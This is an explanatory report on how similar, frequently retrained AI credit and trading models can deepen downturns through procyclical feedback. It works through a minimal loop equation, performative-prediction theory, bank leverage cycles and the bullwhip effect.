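# Procyclical feedback when many institutions retrain similar AI models during the same shock

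## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Banks, investment funds and other financial institutions use statistical and AI models to estimate risk, and update them on recent data. In a downturn, this practice can create a loop called procyclical feedback. Losses raise the models' estimates of risk, and institutions respond by lending less or selling assets, which causes further losses that enter the data for the next update. Economists and regulators worry most about many institutions using similar models when a single event affects all of their data at once.

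Suppose twenty lenders serve the same country, and unemployment jumps from 4% to 7% in one winter. Defaults rise at all twenty. Each lender re-estimates its credit model every quarter, so the same wave of defaults enters twenty sets of training data (the past cases from which a lender estimates its model) before the spring update. All twenty updated models assign higher risk to people with irregular incomes, and all twenty lenders tighten their lending standards. A self-employed electrician has a loan due in May and has always replaced the old loan with a new one. This time all twenty lenders refuse the application. The electrician defaults, as do thousands of others, many of whom would have kept up the payments on a new loan. Their defaults enter the data for the summer update, and the lenders tighten again.

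### Five premises and a conclusion

Written out as an argument, the story needs five things to be true together:

1. Institutions update their models on recent data.
2. The models resemble one another, so the same data move them in much the same way.
3. The shock reaches the data of many institutions at about the same time.
4. The decisions that follow worsen the next round of data.
5. Nobody with enough money leans against the movement by lending or buying while the others withdraw.

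Therefore the downturn goes deeper than it would have gone if the models had differed, or if institutions had updated them at different times.

The conclusion is that similar, frequently updated AI models add to an existing pattern in lending. Lenders cut credit in recessions long before they had machine learning. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, start from the observation that banks lend more freely in good times and pull back when conditions worsen, whatever tools they use. Evidence that credit shrank in a recession therefore doesn't establish that AI models had an effect beyond this pattern.

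The first three premises show only that lenders tighten at the same time. If the shock has made borrowers riskier, twenty careful, unconnected lenders might have done the same. The feedback loop depends on the premise that decisions worsen later data, which is less obvious than it looks. A lender that refuses risky applicants should have fewer defaults among its new loans, so its own later data may improve. The damage has to come indirectly, through borrowers who cannot refinance, employers that lose their credit line and lay off staff, and asset prices that fall because funds are selling. Whether that damage outweighs the benefit of better screening is an empirical question, and the answer could easily differ between mortgages and shares.

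The premise that nobody acts against the movement is also open to doubt. If nineteen lenders refuse a sound borrower, the twentieth can profit by lending. A central bank or a government can also step in. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, an earlier version of the same paper, argued that diverse views dampen shocks because some participants will be right and some wrong, and they will revise their expectations in different directions. On this view, similar models make institutions move together and leave fewer participants to take the other side. But Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, hold that AI may raise systemic risk or help to stabilise the system, depending in part on how those inside the system respond.

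### Shocks, default probabilities and the cycle

A shock is an event that changes outcomes for many institutions at about the same time, such as a sudden rise in unemployment or a collapse in house prices. Even a large fraud that ruins a single lender is not a shock unless its effects spread to other institutions.

A shock usually reaches lending decisions through the probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that a borrower fails to repay within a set period, most often a year. *Headwind or tailwind?*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues (2026), explains that banks use PDs to decide whether to grant a loan and to set credit limits, prices and provisions for expected losses. Banks that calculate capital requirements from their own estimates also use PDs to calculate risk-weighted assets, the total of a bank's loans with riskier loans counted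 more heavily. These banks must hold capital in proportion to that total, so when PDs rise, the same capital supports fewer loans, and a bank that can't raise more capital has to shrink.

Estimates of PD differ in how closely they follow current conditions. In a group of borrowers, for example, 1% might default in an ordinary year and 4% in a recession year, with one recession year in every six. A point-in-time estimate reflects present conditions, so it is near 1% in ordinary years and near 4% in the recession. A through-the-cycle estimate reflects average conditions over a whole cycle, so it stays at about 1.5%, which is too high in ordinary years and far too low in the recession.

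An effect is procyclical if it tends to strengthen the current phase of the economic cycle, though people often use the word loosely for anything that rises and falls with the economy. A point-in-time probability of default (PD) moves with the cycle by design, but it becomes procyclical only when someone acts on it in a way that feeds the cycle. If a bank's PDs doubled and it went on lending as before, there would be no procyclical effect. The effect also occurs in booms, when low defaults bring PD estimates down and credit gets easier. Easy credit helps weak borrowers stay current, which keeps defaults low for a while longer.

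### Retraining, recalibration and fixed models

News can change a deployed model's output in three ways, which writing on AI and financial stability often fails to distinguish. To illustrate the difference, suppose a lender refuses anyone whose probability of default (PD) is above 5%. In calm times before a recession, its model gives a waiter a PD of 2% and a nurse with a short credit history 3%.

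Retraining means re-estimating the model's parameters on data that include recent outcomes. In the new data, restaurant workers have defaulted in large numbers while hospital staff have not. The retrained model might raise the waiter's estimated default probability to 7% and leave the nurse's at 3%. This reverses their ranking, and the lender now refuses the waiter.

Recalibration adjusts the level of the predictions without changing their ranking. The lender notices that defaults are twice the predicted rate and, in the simplest version, doubles every PD. The waiter's PD rises to 4% and the nurse's to 6%. The lender now refuses the nurse, although nothing in the recent data counts against nurses.

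The waiter now works fewer hours, has less money in their current account and is late on a card payment. A lender with a fixed model enters these facts without changing the model's parameters, and the probability of default (PD) comes out at 6%.

A model can therefore be procyclical even if it is never retrained. In a recession, incomes, account balances and payment records worsen for many people at once. A model that correctly links those inputs to default will estimate higher probabilities of default for these borrowers, and a lender that keeps the same cut-off will make fewer loans. If the reduction in lending pushes more households into arrears, the inputs worsen again, which completes the feedback loop.

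The same thing happens in markets, only faster. Suppose a fund limits its loss from a typical day's price move to $10 million. When the typical move is 1%, the fund can hold $1 billion of shares. When the move rises to 2%, the fund can hold only $500 million and has to sell half its shares. If many funds follow the same rule, their sales may push the typical move up to 2.5%, which lowers the maximum holding to $400 million. Every fund has used the same formula throughout. Similarly, a large language model's advice about a bank's shares can change with the morning's headlines, even though its developer may have finished training it months ago.

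A fund that recomputes volatility from the last sixty trading days could describe that as updating a parameter or as reading a new input. This report treats it as an input so long as the formula stays the same. The distinction hardly matters for the cycle, since any backward-looking, data-driven process will estimate risk as low in quiet times and high after a crisis, as Daníelsson and colleagues wrote in 2019. It matters a good deal for remedies, because a lender that freezes its model for the length of a crisis stops retraining it but still feeds it new inputs.

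Retraining and point-in-time estimates also do not always go together. If a bank refits a model every month on twenty years of data, the model's estimates may barely change in a recession. Estimates from a model that has not been retrained for five years may still swing widely if its inputs include the unemployment rate.

It can be hard to tell from the outside which route an institution has taken. Buchetti and colleagues studied PDs that banks in four large euro-area economies assigned to private firms before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. As public attention to AI grew, banks lowered their estimates for borrowers in highly AI-exposed industries by about 5%, which would take a PD of 2.0% to 1.9%. Many lenders moved the same way on the same news, acting on expectations well before the technology's effects could show up fully in defaults. The shift was small and favourable,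 but it shows that lenders can revise PDs in the same direction without first seeing a common wave of defaults.

### Where the concern came from

The worry about AI in particular dates from at least November 2017, when the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a report on it. The FSB, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, warned that correlated risks could follow if many firms came to use similar machine-learning programmes for credit scoring or trading. It said this might happen if traders who use machine learning do better than the rest and others copy them, but that there was no evidence of this at the time.

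The fullest early statement of the argument is in a paper by Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann, published in 2022. They reason that AI is good at finding the best available method of managing risk, so institutions that adopt it will settle on a few similar methods that use the same public data. Regulation and shared industry practice also make the methods more similar. The methods work well in ordinary times, which builds trust and encourages risk-taking. When an unexpected shock comes, systems that measure risk in similar ways all fail to anticipate it and then update their models in similar ways. The institutions therefore change their portfolios at the same time, possibly in a fire sale. As a precedent, they point to the summer of 2007, when the algorithms of quantitative funds sold together and the prices of certain assets fell sharply. That episode is good evidence that automated strategies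 can lead funds to sell at the same time. It is weaker evidence about retraining, because funds with similar holdings and fixed loss limits could have sold together without retraining their models. The rest of the argument relies on economic theory, and the paper doesn't measure how similar different firms' models are.

Gensler and Bailey (2020) brought the concern to a wider audience with *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, partly because Gensler went on to chair the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They set out five pathways by which broad adoption of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) could make finance more fragile. One of them starts from shared data. A summary by MIT Sloan, the business school where Gensler then taught, quotes their view that models built on the same datasets will probably give highly correlated predictions, "causing crowding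 and herding". This is a loose use of "herding". Economists often use the word more strictly, as the later sections do, to mean that an investor sets private information aside in order to follow others. Two lenders who bought the same dataset may act alike without knowing of each other, and that would not be herding in the strict sense.

By 2025 official reports routinely listed the idea, though not always first. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a paper for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) rank the features of AI that could worsen systemic risk. They place model uniformity third, behind the difficulty of monitoring AI systems and the concentration of suppliers. Speed, which they say can amplify procyclicality, comes fifth.

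### What institutions do in 2025 and 2026

Most financial firms now use AI for something. A global survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), puts the share of firms adopting it at 81%, with young technology companies ahead of established ones. In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have run four surveys, the latest of which is reported in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024), and to 86% in the latest survey, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026).

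These percentages count firms, so a bank that uses AI to summarise documents counts as much as one that uses it to set credit limits. Some firms do use AI in ways that matter for the loop. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the ECB's special feature on the subject, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), reports growing use by banks and asset managers in credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. The same summary warns that the surveys differ in their definitions and populations, so the British, European and global numbers aren't directly comparable.

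Autonomous trading is much rarer. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference in June that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. She added in *Agents of change* (Breeden 2026) that this could change quickly, and that AI agents that respond alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in times of stress. An agent here is a system that carries out a chain of actions without a person directing each step. The danger Breeden describes comes from fixed models responding to the same inputs, so it doesn't require retraining.

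The British survey fits that remark. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying the Financial Times in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), reports that 80% of respondents have deployed AI agents but only 2% give them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expect agents to execute trades within the next year, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades on its own. The percentages are rough because about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire and they reported on themselves.

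Systems with little autonomy can still act quickly and contribute to the feedback loop. Conventional trading algorithms, which are not agents in this sense, already execute trades far faster than any person could. The loop requires only that decisions follow the models' estimates, even if people make the final decisions. If loan officers at twenty banks all defer to a score, the outcome for the electrician is about the same as if the models had refused the loans themselves.

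The survey offers indirect evidence about how similar firms' models are. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, a figure also reported in Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, and only 24% of firms say they understand their third-party systems in depth. The 79% figure is mainly relevant to outages, since two banks can rent servers from the same company and run unrelated credit models on them. The 53% figure is more relevant to model similarity, but it also covers many different products from many suppliers.

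None of these figures measures how often firms re-estimate their credit or trading models, so even near-universal adoption wouldn't settle the premise about updating. How soon retraining can reflect a shock depends partly on how soon outcomes are known. A lender learns of a default when it happens, but can't confirm that a borrower has avoided default for a year until the year is over. A model of one-year default therefore needs loans with at least a year of history, and monthly retraining doesn't remove that delay. The outcomes a short-term trading model predicts are known within days, sometimes within seconds. In consumer credit, feedback through retraining would therefore take quarters or years, while a fixed model can respond to new account data the same day.

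## How retraining changes the data it learns from

In the example of the twenty lenders, the feedback depends on how much weight each update gives to recent defaults and how many later defaults the lenders' own caution causes. A single equation containing both quantities can show when the feedback fades, when it keeps growing, and what slower updating can do to limit it. The equation is crude, but much the same two quantities matter in the richer versions that computer scientists and economists have studied.

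### A minimal loop

Let x be the gap between lenders' average estimate of the probability of default (PD) and its normal level. If lenders usually expect 2% of borrowers to default and now expect 5%, x is 3 percentage points. Let s be the shock, meaning the rise in the default rate that would have come whatever lenders did. In the next quarter, the default rate exceeds its normal level by

s(t+1) + g·x(t)

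The second term is the increase in defaults that lenders cause by acting on their previous estimate. Its size depends on the loop gain, g. With g = 0.5, each extra percentage point of estimated risk leads lenders to tighten credit enough to add half a point to the next quarter's default rate.

When lenders update, they give the new default rate a weight of w and their old estimate a weight of 1 − w. A short training window means a high w.

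x(t+1) = (1 − w)·x(t) + w·[s(t+1) + g·x(t)]

Collecting the terms in x(t) gives

x(t+1) = [1 − w(1 − g)]·x(t) + w·s(t+1)

The expression in square brackets is the share of this quarter's gap that carries over into the next quarter if there is no further shock.

Suppose a recession adds 2 percentage points to the default rate in each of four quarters. Starting from x = 0, the gap in lenders' estimates changes as follows.

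| Weight on new data and loop gain | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.8, g = 0.5 | 1.60 | 2.56 | 3.14 | 3.48 |
| w = 0.8, g = 0 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| w = 0.1, g = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| w = 0.1, g = 0 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

With fast updating and no feedback, the estimate rises to 2 points, the true size of the shock. With feedback, it rises to about 3.5 points. This is close to accurate, since the default rate is by then about 3.6 points above normal, but the recession caused only 2 of those points and the lenders caused the other 1.6. With slow updating, feedback adds about 0.3 points to the default rate in the fourth quarter and hardly changes the estimate.

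If the shock never ended, fast and slow updaters would reach the same gap, x = s/(1 − g), which is 4 points in this example. The value of w affects only how quickly the gap reaches that level and how quickly it closes afterwards. Once the recession ends, the gap shrinks by 40% a quarter for fast updaters but only 5% for slow ones, so slow updaters stay somewhat too cautious for years, a drawback considered in the section on through-the-cycle smoothing.

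The value of 0.5 for g is illustrative. Estimates of how real lenders respond appear with the evidence on ratings and credit models. A fixed model that uses current account data can behave as if w were close to 1, so w does not have to describe retraining.

### Two kinds of instability

A gap dies out over time if the share that carries over lies between −1 and 1, which requires w(1 − g) to lie between 0 and 2. The gap does not die out if w(1 − g) is 0 or less, or 2 or more.

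If g is 1 or more, tightening reinforces itself. At exactly 1, the whole gap carries over every quarter whatever the value of w, so a passing shock leaves lenders permanently more cautious. At g = 1.2, the gap grows by 16% a quarter when w is 0.8, doubling in about five quarters, and by 2% a quarter when w is 0.1, doubling in about 35. Slower updating doesn't stop the gap from growing, but the 30 extra quarters could still be very valuable because they would give a central bank or new lenders time to act.

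A negative g means that tightening improves the next round of data. In lending, this happens if the benefit of better screening outweighs the indirect damage. A mildly negative g dampens the feedback, since any rise in estimated risk partly reverses itself. But if g is below −1, the correction is bigger than the error that prompted it. For example, if g = −2 and lenders use only the latest quarter's data (w = 1), a one-off shock of 1 point leads them to tighten so much that the default rate then falls to 2 points below normal. They relax, and it rises to 4 points above normal, then swings to 8 points below. A real default rate could not fall that far, so the swings would hit a limit. With w = 0.5, the error in the lenders' risk estimate would go from 0.5 to −0.25 to 0.125 points, and the disturbance would fade. In general, the disturbance fades if lenders update slowly enough to keep w below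 2/(1 − g), which is two-thirds in this example.

A regulator who wants lenders to update more slowly therefore needs some idea of which problem the lenders have. Estimates that swing above and below normal with each update suggest overshooting, while a steady drift away from normal after a shock has passed suggests a gain of 1 or more.

Default data arrive late. If lenders' caution takes an extra quarter to show up in their figures, a gain between −1 and 1 is still safe, because the absolute values of the weights on past estimates add up to less than 1. A self-reinforcing loop with g above 1 still grows without limit, but more slowly. Overshooting becomes harder to control. With g = −2, the extra quarter lowers the highest safe value of w from two-thirds to one-half.

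### What a single lender can see

Suppose twenty lenders each have 5% of the market, and g for the whole market is 0.5. If all twenty raise their estimates by 1 point, the default rate rises by half a point. If only one does, the average estimate rises by 0.05 points and the default rate by 0.025 points, so that lender's own loop gain is 0.025. It would calculate that its own reactions multiply a lasting shock by 1/(1 − 0.025), an increase of less than 3%. The reactions of all twenty lenders together multiply the shock by 1/(1 − 0.5), which doubles it.

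The lender could hardly detect the effect in its own data. With 10,000 loans and a 2% default rate, chance will typically move its measured default rate about 0.14 percentage points from the true rate, more than five times the effect of its own tightening. A trial in which it tightened alone for a quarter would suggest that tightening is harmless, which is true for one lender but not for twenty tightening together. Past downturns are not much more help, because defaults rose after everyone tightened but would also have risen if lenders had correctly anticipated the downturn.

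Even a lender that understood this feedback would have little reason to lend more. It would bear the full risk of the extra loans, while most of the benefit would go to its nineteen competitors through borrowers who stayed solvent. Economists call this an externality, a standard reason for regulating behavior that is sensible for each firm.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general theory of models whose predictions change the outcomes they are meant to predict. The paper calls such predictions "performative" and gives an example from banking. A bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

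In their framework, θ stands for a model's parameters. Using the model produces data with distribution D(θ), because people's circumstances and outcomes depend partly on decisions based on the model. The developer then retrains by finding the parameters that would have had the lowest average loss (a measure of prediction error) on that data, puts the new model to use, collects new data and repeats. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model.

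Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. The three symbols have exact meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε times d. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
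- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss function can change as either the parameters or the data change.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, the least amount by which it curves upwards around its lowest point. A high γ means that the best parameters are sharply defined.

The proof starts with two models a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Since the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, this change moves its lowest point by at most βεd/γ. After one round of retraining, the two models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold.

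The minimal loop is a special case. When a model estimates a default rate by minimising squared error, β equals γ, and ε is the absolute value of g. Retraining on only the latest data means w = 1. The condition of Perdomo and colleagues then requires a loop gain between −1 and 1, as in the equation. Because ε has no sign, their condition rules out both self-reinforcing and overshooting feedback without distinguishing between them.

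The paper also gives an example in which retraining never settles. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one-half, and 1 otherwise. If the model predicts 0, the outcome is 1, so retraining changes the prediction to 1. The outcome is then 0, and the predictions keep alternating between 0 and 1. A government that rescued an industry only when forecasters expected it to fail would create a similar cycle. No finite ε describes the example, because a tiny change in the prediction around one-half reverses the outcome.

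Lenders' cut-offs create the same kind of jump for an individual borrower, who gets a loan at a probability of default (PD) of 4.9% and is refused at 5.1%. Across thousands of borrowers with different PDs, a small change in the model moves only a few across the cut-off, so the total response can still be smooth. It would not be smooth if many borrowers had PDs just below a common cut-off.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions does not hold. If the loss has no curvature, for example, retraining can jump between 1 and −1 for ever, however weakly the data respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise states that convergence is not guaranteed when a condition fails. Plenty of systems outside the theorem may well settle down anyway. But the loss of a neural network is generally not convex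 in its parameters, so the guarantee does not directly cover many of the AI models that regulators worry about.

Retraining can also converge more easily than the basic theorem suggests, because in many settings part of the data would be the same whichever model was in use. Lee and Zrnic allow for this in *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) and find that εβ/γ falls by the share of the data that is unaffected. If that share is at least 40%, an εβ/γ of 1.2 falls to 0.72 or less and retraining converges. In lending, the unaffected part might be borrowers who have no need to refinance. Their share probably falls in a recession, when more households and firms run short of cash.

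### Accuracy and harm

A stable model is accurate about the world it helps to create, so stability is a weaker reason to favor a model than it sounds. Another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a coin whose bias depends on the score it receives, illustrates this when applied to default. Borrowers fall into two equal groups. Without feedback, 60% of the high-risk group and 40% of the low-risk group would default. A model gives each group a score, and for every percentage point the score is above or below 50%, the group's true default rate moves 0.3 percentage points in the same direction.

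The only stable model predicts that 64% of the high-risk group will default, and about 64% do. The difference between this rate and one-half is μ/(1 − ε), where μ = 0.1 is the original difference and ε = 0.3. This formula has the same form as s/(1 − g) in the minimal loop. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong, although 4 in every 100 members of the group default only because of their score.

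In this example, a lender who accounts for the feedback and minimises average prediction error would choose a harsher model. That model gives borrowers in the high-risk group a 75% chance of default, and 67.5% of them default. Its scores no longer match the default rate, but outcomes are easier to predict when that rate is further from 50%, and this reduces the error by more than the mismatch adds. Because prediction error does not measure the harm that defaults do, a lender who fully understands the feedback can minimise that error and still leave borrowers worse off.

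The paper's only credit data concern a different kind of feedback. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who respond to a scoring model by changing features such as their number of open credit lines. These changes affect the applicants' scores but not whether they default, which is fixed by the original dataset. The simulation doesn't include borrowers who default because no one will renew their loans, so it offers little guidance on how large g is in a recession.

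### Many learners at once

The basic theory covers only one learner, but procyclicality involves many. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues extended the convergence result to several learners whose data depend on everyone's models. They require the squares of the learners' individual εβ/γ values to add up to less than 1.

For twenty equal lenders with a market-wide gain of 0.5, each lender's data respond to the whole set of twenty models with a sensitivity of 0.5 divided by the square root of 20, or about 0.11. The rule squares these twenty sensitivities, sums them to get 0.25, and takes the square root, which gives 0.5, the same as the market-wide gain. Convergence therefore depends on the market-wide gain, not on the 0.025 that a single lender would find by testing itself.

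*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies the effect of large collective influence, using the example of hedge funds that all try to predict the same price from the same economic data. Each fund has an influence, which can represent its capital, and the collective influence is the sum. The funds improve their models a little each round, at a speed set by a learning rate that plays much the same role as w. Piliouras and Yu proved that for given levels of influence, small enough learning rates bring the funds to a single stable point, but that for any fixed learning rate, however small, the predictions can become chaotic once collective influence is large enough. Chaotic here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate.

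The minimal loop shows why adding funds has this effect. Suppose each fund contributes −1 to the loop gain and uses w = 0.1. With n funds, stability requires 0.1 × (1 + n) to be less than 2. The loop therefore settles with eighteen funds but not with twenty, although no individual fund has changed its behaviour. In the minimal loop, the swings would then grow. Piliouras and Yu confine the funds' parameters to a fixed range, so the swings can't grow without limit and may become irregular instead.

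In Piliouras and Yu's outcome equation, the funds' combined prediction has a negative sign, so a higher prediction leads to a lower outcome. This overshooting feedback fits a crowded trade, where funds that expect a share to do well buy it today and leave less profit for tomorrow. It also fits traffic forecasts that send drivers onto a road expected to be quiet. It doesn't fit a credit crunch, in which a prediction of more defaults brings more defaults, so the chaos result isn't evidence that similar credit models will deepen recessions. The result does support the narrower claim that a market can become unstable because more participants adopt the same method, even if each of them updates carefully.

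### Why a stable mixture can coexist with a deep downturn

A recent result seems to remove most of these worries. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that "no-regret" algorithms, a very broad class of learning methods, lead to stability without any assumption about how people respond to predictions. An algorithm has no regret if any amount by which its average loss exceeds that of the best single model chosen with hindsight shrinks towards zero over a long run. Common versions of gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, qualify when the loss is convex.

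The stable object is a mixture of all the models the learner has used so far, from which it picks one at random each time it needs a model. Averaged over the data that these models produced, no single replacement would have done better than the mixture by more than the average regret. Farina and Perdomo extend the proof to any number of learners, however influential, and to data that depend on the whole history of past models. The extension to history matters for credit because firms that closed last year don't reopen when lenders relax their standards.

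Unlike the learner in Perdomo and colleagues, theirs fits each new model to all past data, not only the latest batch, so the weight on new data falls steadily as data accumulates. In the example that alternated 0, 1, 0, 1, this learner predicts the average of all past outcomes, and its predictions settle close to one-half. This agrees with the minimal loop, where a lower w stops the overshooting.

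Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result helps to explain why common learning methods don't produce runaway feedback. That is right in their sense of stability, but that sense is limited. Suppose a market has a tipping point. When lenders' estimated probability of default is below 6%, they renew loans freely and 2% of borrowers default. Above 6%, they stop renewing and 10% default. A model that predicts 2% and a model that predicts 10% are both stable, because each prediction comes true when lenders act on it. In the bad state, a lender that switched to predicting 2% would make larger errors on its current data, and so would have good reason to switch back.

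Regret doesn't capture the loss because it compares models on the same observed defaults. It measures whether another model would have predicted those defaults better, not whether lenders would have seen fewer defaults had they used another model all along. Farina and Perdomo point to earlier work with examples in which a stable solution is the worst possible one, even when judged by prediction error.

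Stability also falls short of safety in other ways. The guarantee covers an average over many rounds, and an average over forty quarters can look fine even if four of them were terrible. With many lenders, the random draw picks one past date and gives every lender the model it had on that date, so a draw may well make them all cautious together. Banks also don't usually choose at random among their old credit models, and one that did might find it hard to explain its decisions to a rejected applicant.

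The tipping point also qualifies what the minimal loop implies about slow updating. Slower updating can prevent a collapse after a brief shock, although it only postpones one if the shock lasts. Suppose a one-quarter shock raises the default rate from 2% to 8%. Lenders with w = 0.8 raise their estimate to 6.8%, stop renewing loans and end up in the bad state, even though the shock has passed. Lenders with w = 0.1 raise theirs only to 2.6%, keep lending and return to normal. They would cross the 6% tipping point only if defaults stayed at 8% for eleven quarters.

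### Banks that estimate risk from past prices

Economists studied similar loops in bank borrowing before computer scientists coined the term "performative prediction". Leverage is the ratio of a bank's assets to its own capital. Many banks limit it using Value-at-Risk, the loss they expect to exceed only rarely, say one time in a hundred. Like the fund with a fixed loss limit, a bank under this rule has to halve its leverage when its estimate of volatility doubles. It estimates volatility from past prices, which its own trades have helped to move.

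Aymanns and Farmer (2014), in *The dynamics of the leverage cycle*, simulated a market with one bank, three shares and a "noise trader" representing everyone else. The bank's estimate of risk gave the latest period a weight of 10%. When the bank did not adjust its leverage to this estimate, share prices stayed within a fairly narrow range. When it did, prices repeatedly rose gradually and then collapsed. The estimate of risk was lowest just before each crash. Calm prices had allowed the bank to borrow and buy more, until its holdings were so large relative to its capital that a slight fall in prices set off a wave of selling.

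Aymanns and Farmer then removed all randomness and reduced the model to a single investor with one asset and fixed capital. The cycles continued and appeared to be chaotic. In the minimal loop, the original cause is always a shock, s. The leverage model needs no outside shock, because the investor's own trading creates the volatility. This is a stronger claim about feedback than the example of the twenty lenders, but it is harder to test because real markets always have some news that could explain the volatility.

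Shorter memories generally made the simulated market less stable. Aymanns and Farmer observe that quick updating may help an individual bank respond to danger while destabilising the system. But the range of stable outcomes also began to shrink when memories became very long, once the weight on the latest period dropped below about 4%. They don't fully understand why, but suspect an interaction with the speed at which the noise trader returns to a balanced portfolio. If so, the most stable memory length in a real market would depend on who else trades there, and the figure from the simulation shouldn't guide policy. *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle*, a 2015 follow-up, uses a memory of about two years, which is typical of market practice, and finds that memory length matters more than any other parameter for the length of the cycle. A two-year memory puts a weight of roughly 12% on the latest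 quarter.

*When panic makes you blind* (Mazzarisi, Lillo and Marmi, 2018) models thirty banks that invest in sixty assets. The banks trade often to keep leverage on target, and less often they revise the target itself using a new estimate of risk. A memory parameter, 1 − w, sets how much of the old estimate carries over into the new one. With a long memory, leverage and estimated risk settle at constant levels. As the memory shortens, leverage starts to alternate between a high and a low value, then among four values, then eight, and finally becomes chaotic.

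Alternation between two values is a sign of overshooting. Banks that overestimate risk cut their leverage and so do less of the trading that amplifies price moves, which makes the next period quiet. Their next risk estimate is therefore low, and they borrow heavily again. Measured from one target decision to the next, g is negative, but within that interval each bank's sales push prices further down, which leads to more sales. The sign of the feedback can therefore depend on the length of time over which it is measured.

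An estimate can therefore have a shorter memory than its daily update suggests. Mazzarisi and colleagues give the example of an estimate that keeps 97% of its old value each day. If the bank revises its leverage target once a month, only about 40% of the old estimate remains at the next revision, so w is about 0.6.

*Analysis of bank leverage via dynamical systems and deep neural networks* (Lillo, Livieri and colleagues, 2021) simplified the model to one representative bank and one asset, so it can be compared directly with the minimal loop. Here φ is the share of one moment's price move that the bank's trading passes on to the next. If the asset is liquid, the loop gain g at the resting point is −φ/(1 − φ), which falls below −1 once φ passes one-half. At φ = 0.73, a value the paper uses as an illustration, g is about −2.7, and leverage settles only if w is below about 0.54.

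They also fitted the model to quarterly data on about 5,000 US commercial banks from 2001 to 2014. They trained a neural network to recover the model's parameters from a million simulated leverage histories, then applied it to the real ones. About 12% of banks had parameters in the region where chaos is possible, and the share was higher among large banks than small ones. A separate test, which doesn't assume the model, classified 23% of banks' histories as chaotic and 64% as random. The chaotic share was 29% among the largest fifth of banks and 18% among the smallest fifth.

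This is weak evidence that the mechanism operates in practice. Each history contains 59 data points. When Lillo and colleagues tried the separate test on simulated histories of that length, it classified up to 38% of those from outside the chaotic region as chaotic. The fit also assumes that the model generated the data and that every bank's investments are equally liquid. Bank leverage changes for many other reasons, including mergers and new capital rules. The difference between large and small banks gives some support, since large banks are more likely to manage market risk as the model describes, but it doesn't show whether their trading moved prices.

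### Orders in a supply chain

The best-known result on how re-estimation amplifies fluctuations comes from supply-chain research. Shops' orders to manufacturers often vary much more than their sales to customers, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how much of the extra variation can be caused by forecasting alone.

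A shop waits L periods for a delivery. It forecasts demand as the average of the last p periods and aims to have L periods' worth of forecast demand in stock or on order. Each period it replaces what it has just sold and adjusts for any change in its target. When a new observation enters the average and the oldest one drops out, the forecast changes by the difference between them divided by p, and the target changes by L times as much. The order therefore equals (1 + L/p) times the latest demand minus L/p times the demand that has dropped out. If demand in one period is independent of demand in another, the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)², or

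1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Chen and colleagues show that this is a lower limit, because a safety stock that depends on recent variability makes orders swing more. For a delivery time of four periods and a four-period average, orders vary at least five times as much as demand. With a twenty-period average, the minimum falls to about 1.5 times.

Customers in this model buy the same amount whatever the shop orders, so the loop gain is zero. The amplification arises because the shop applies each new estimate to its entire stock at once. Banks face a similar problem with their loan books. If a bank has $100 billion of loans and a twelfth of them fall due each quarter, it must make about $8.3 billion of new loans a quarter to stay the same size. If a new risk estimate leads it to shrink the book by 5% within a quarter, new lending has to fall to $3.3 billion, a cut of 60%. To a borrower whose loan falls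 due that quarter, a modest revision of the bank's estimate looks like a sudden stop in lending. The more the bank cuts new lending for each point of estimated risk, the larger g also is.

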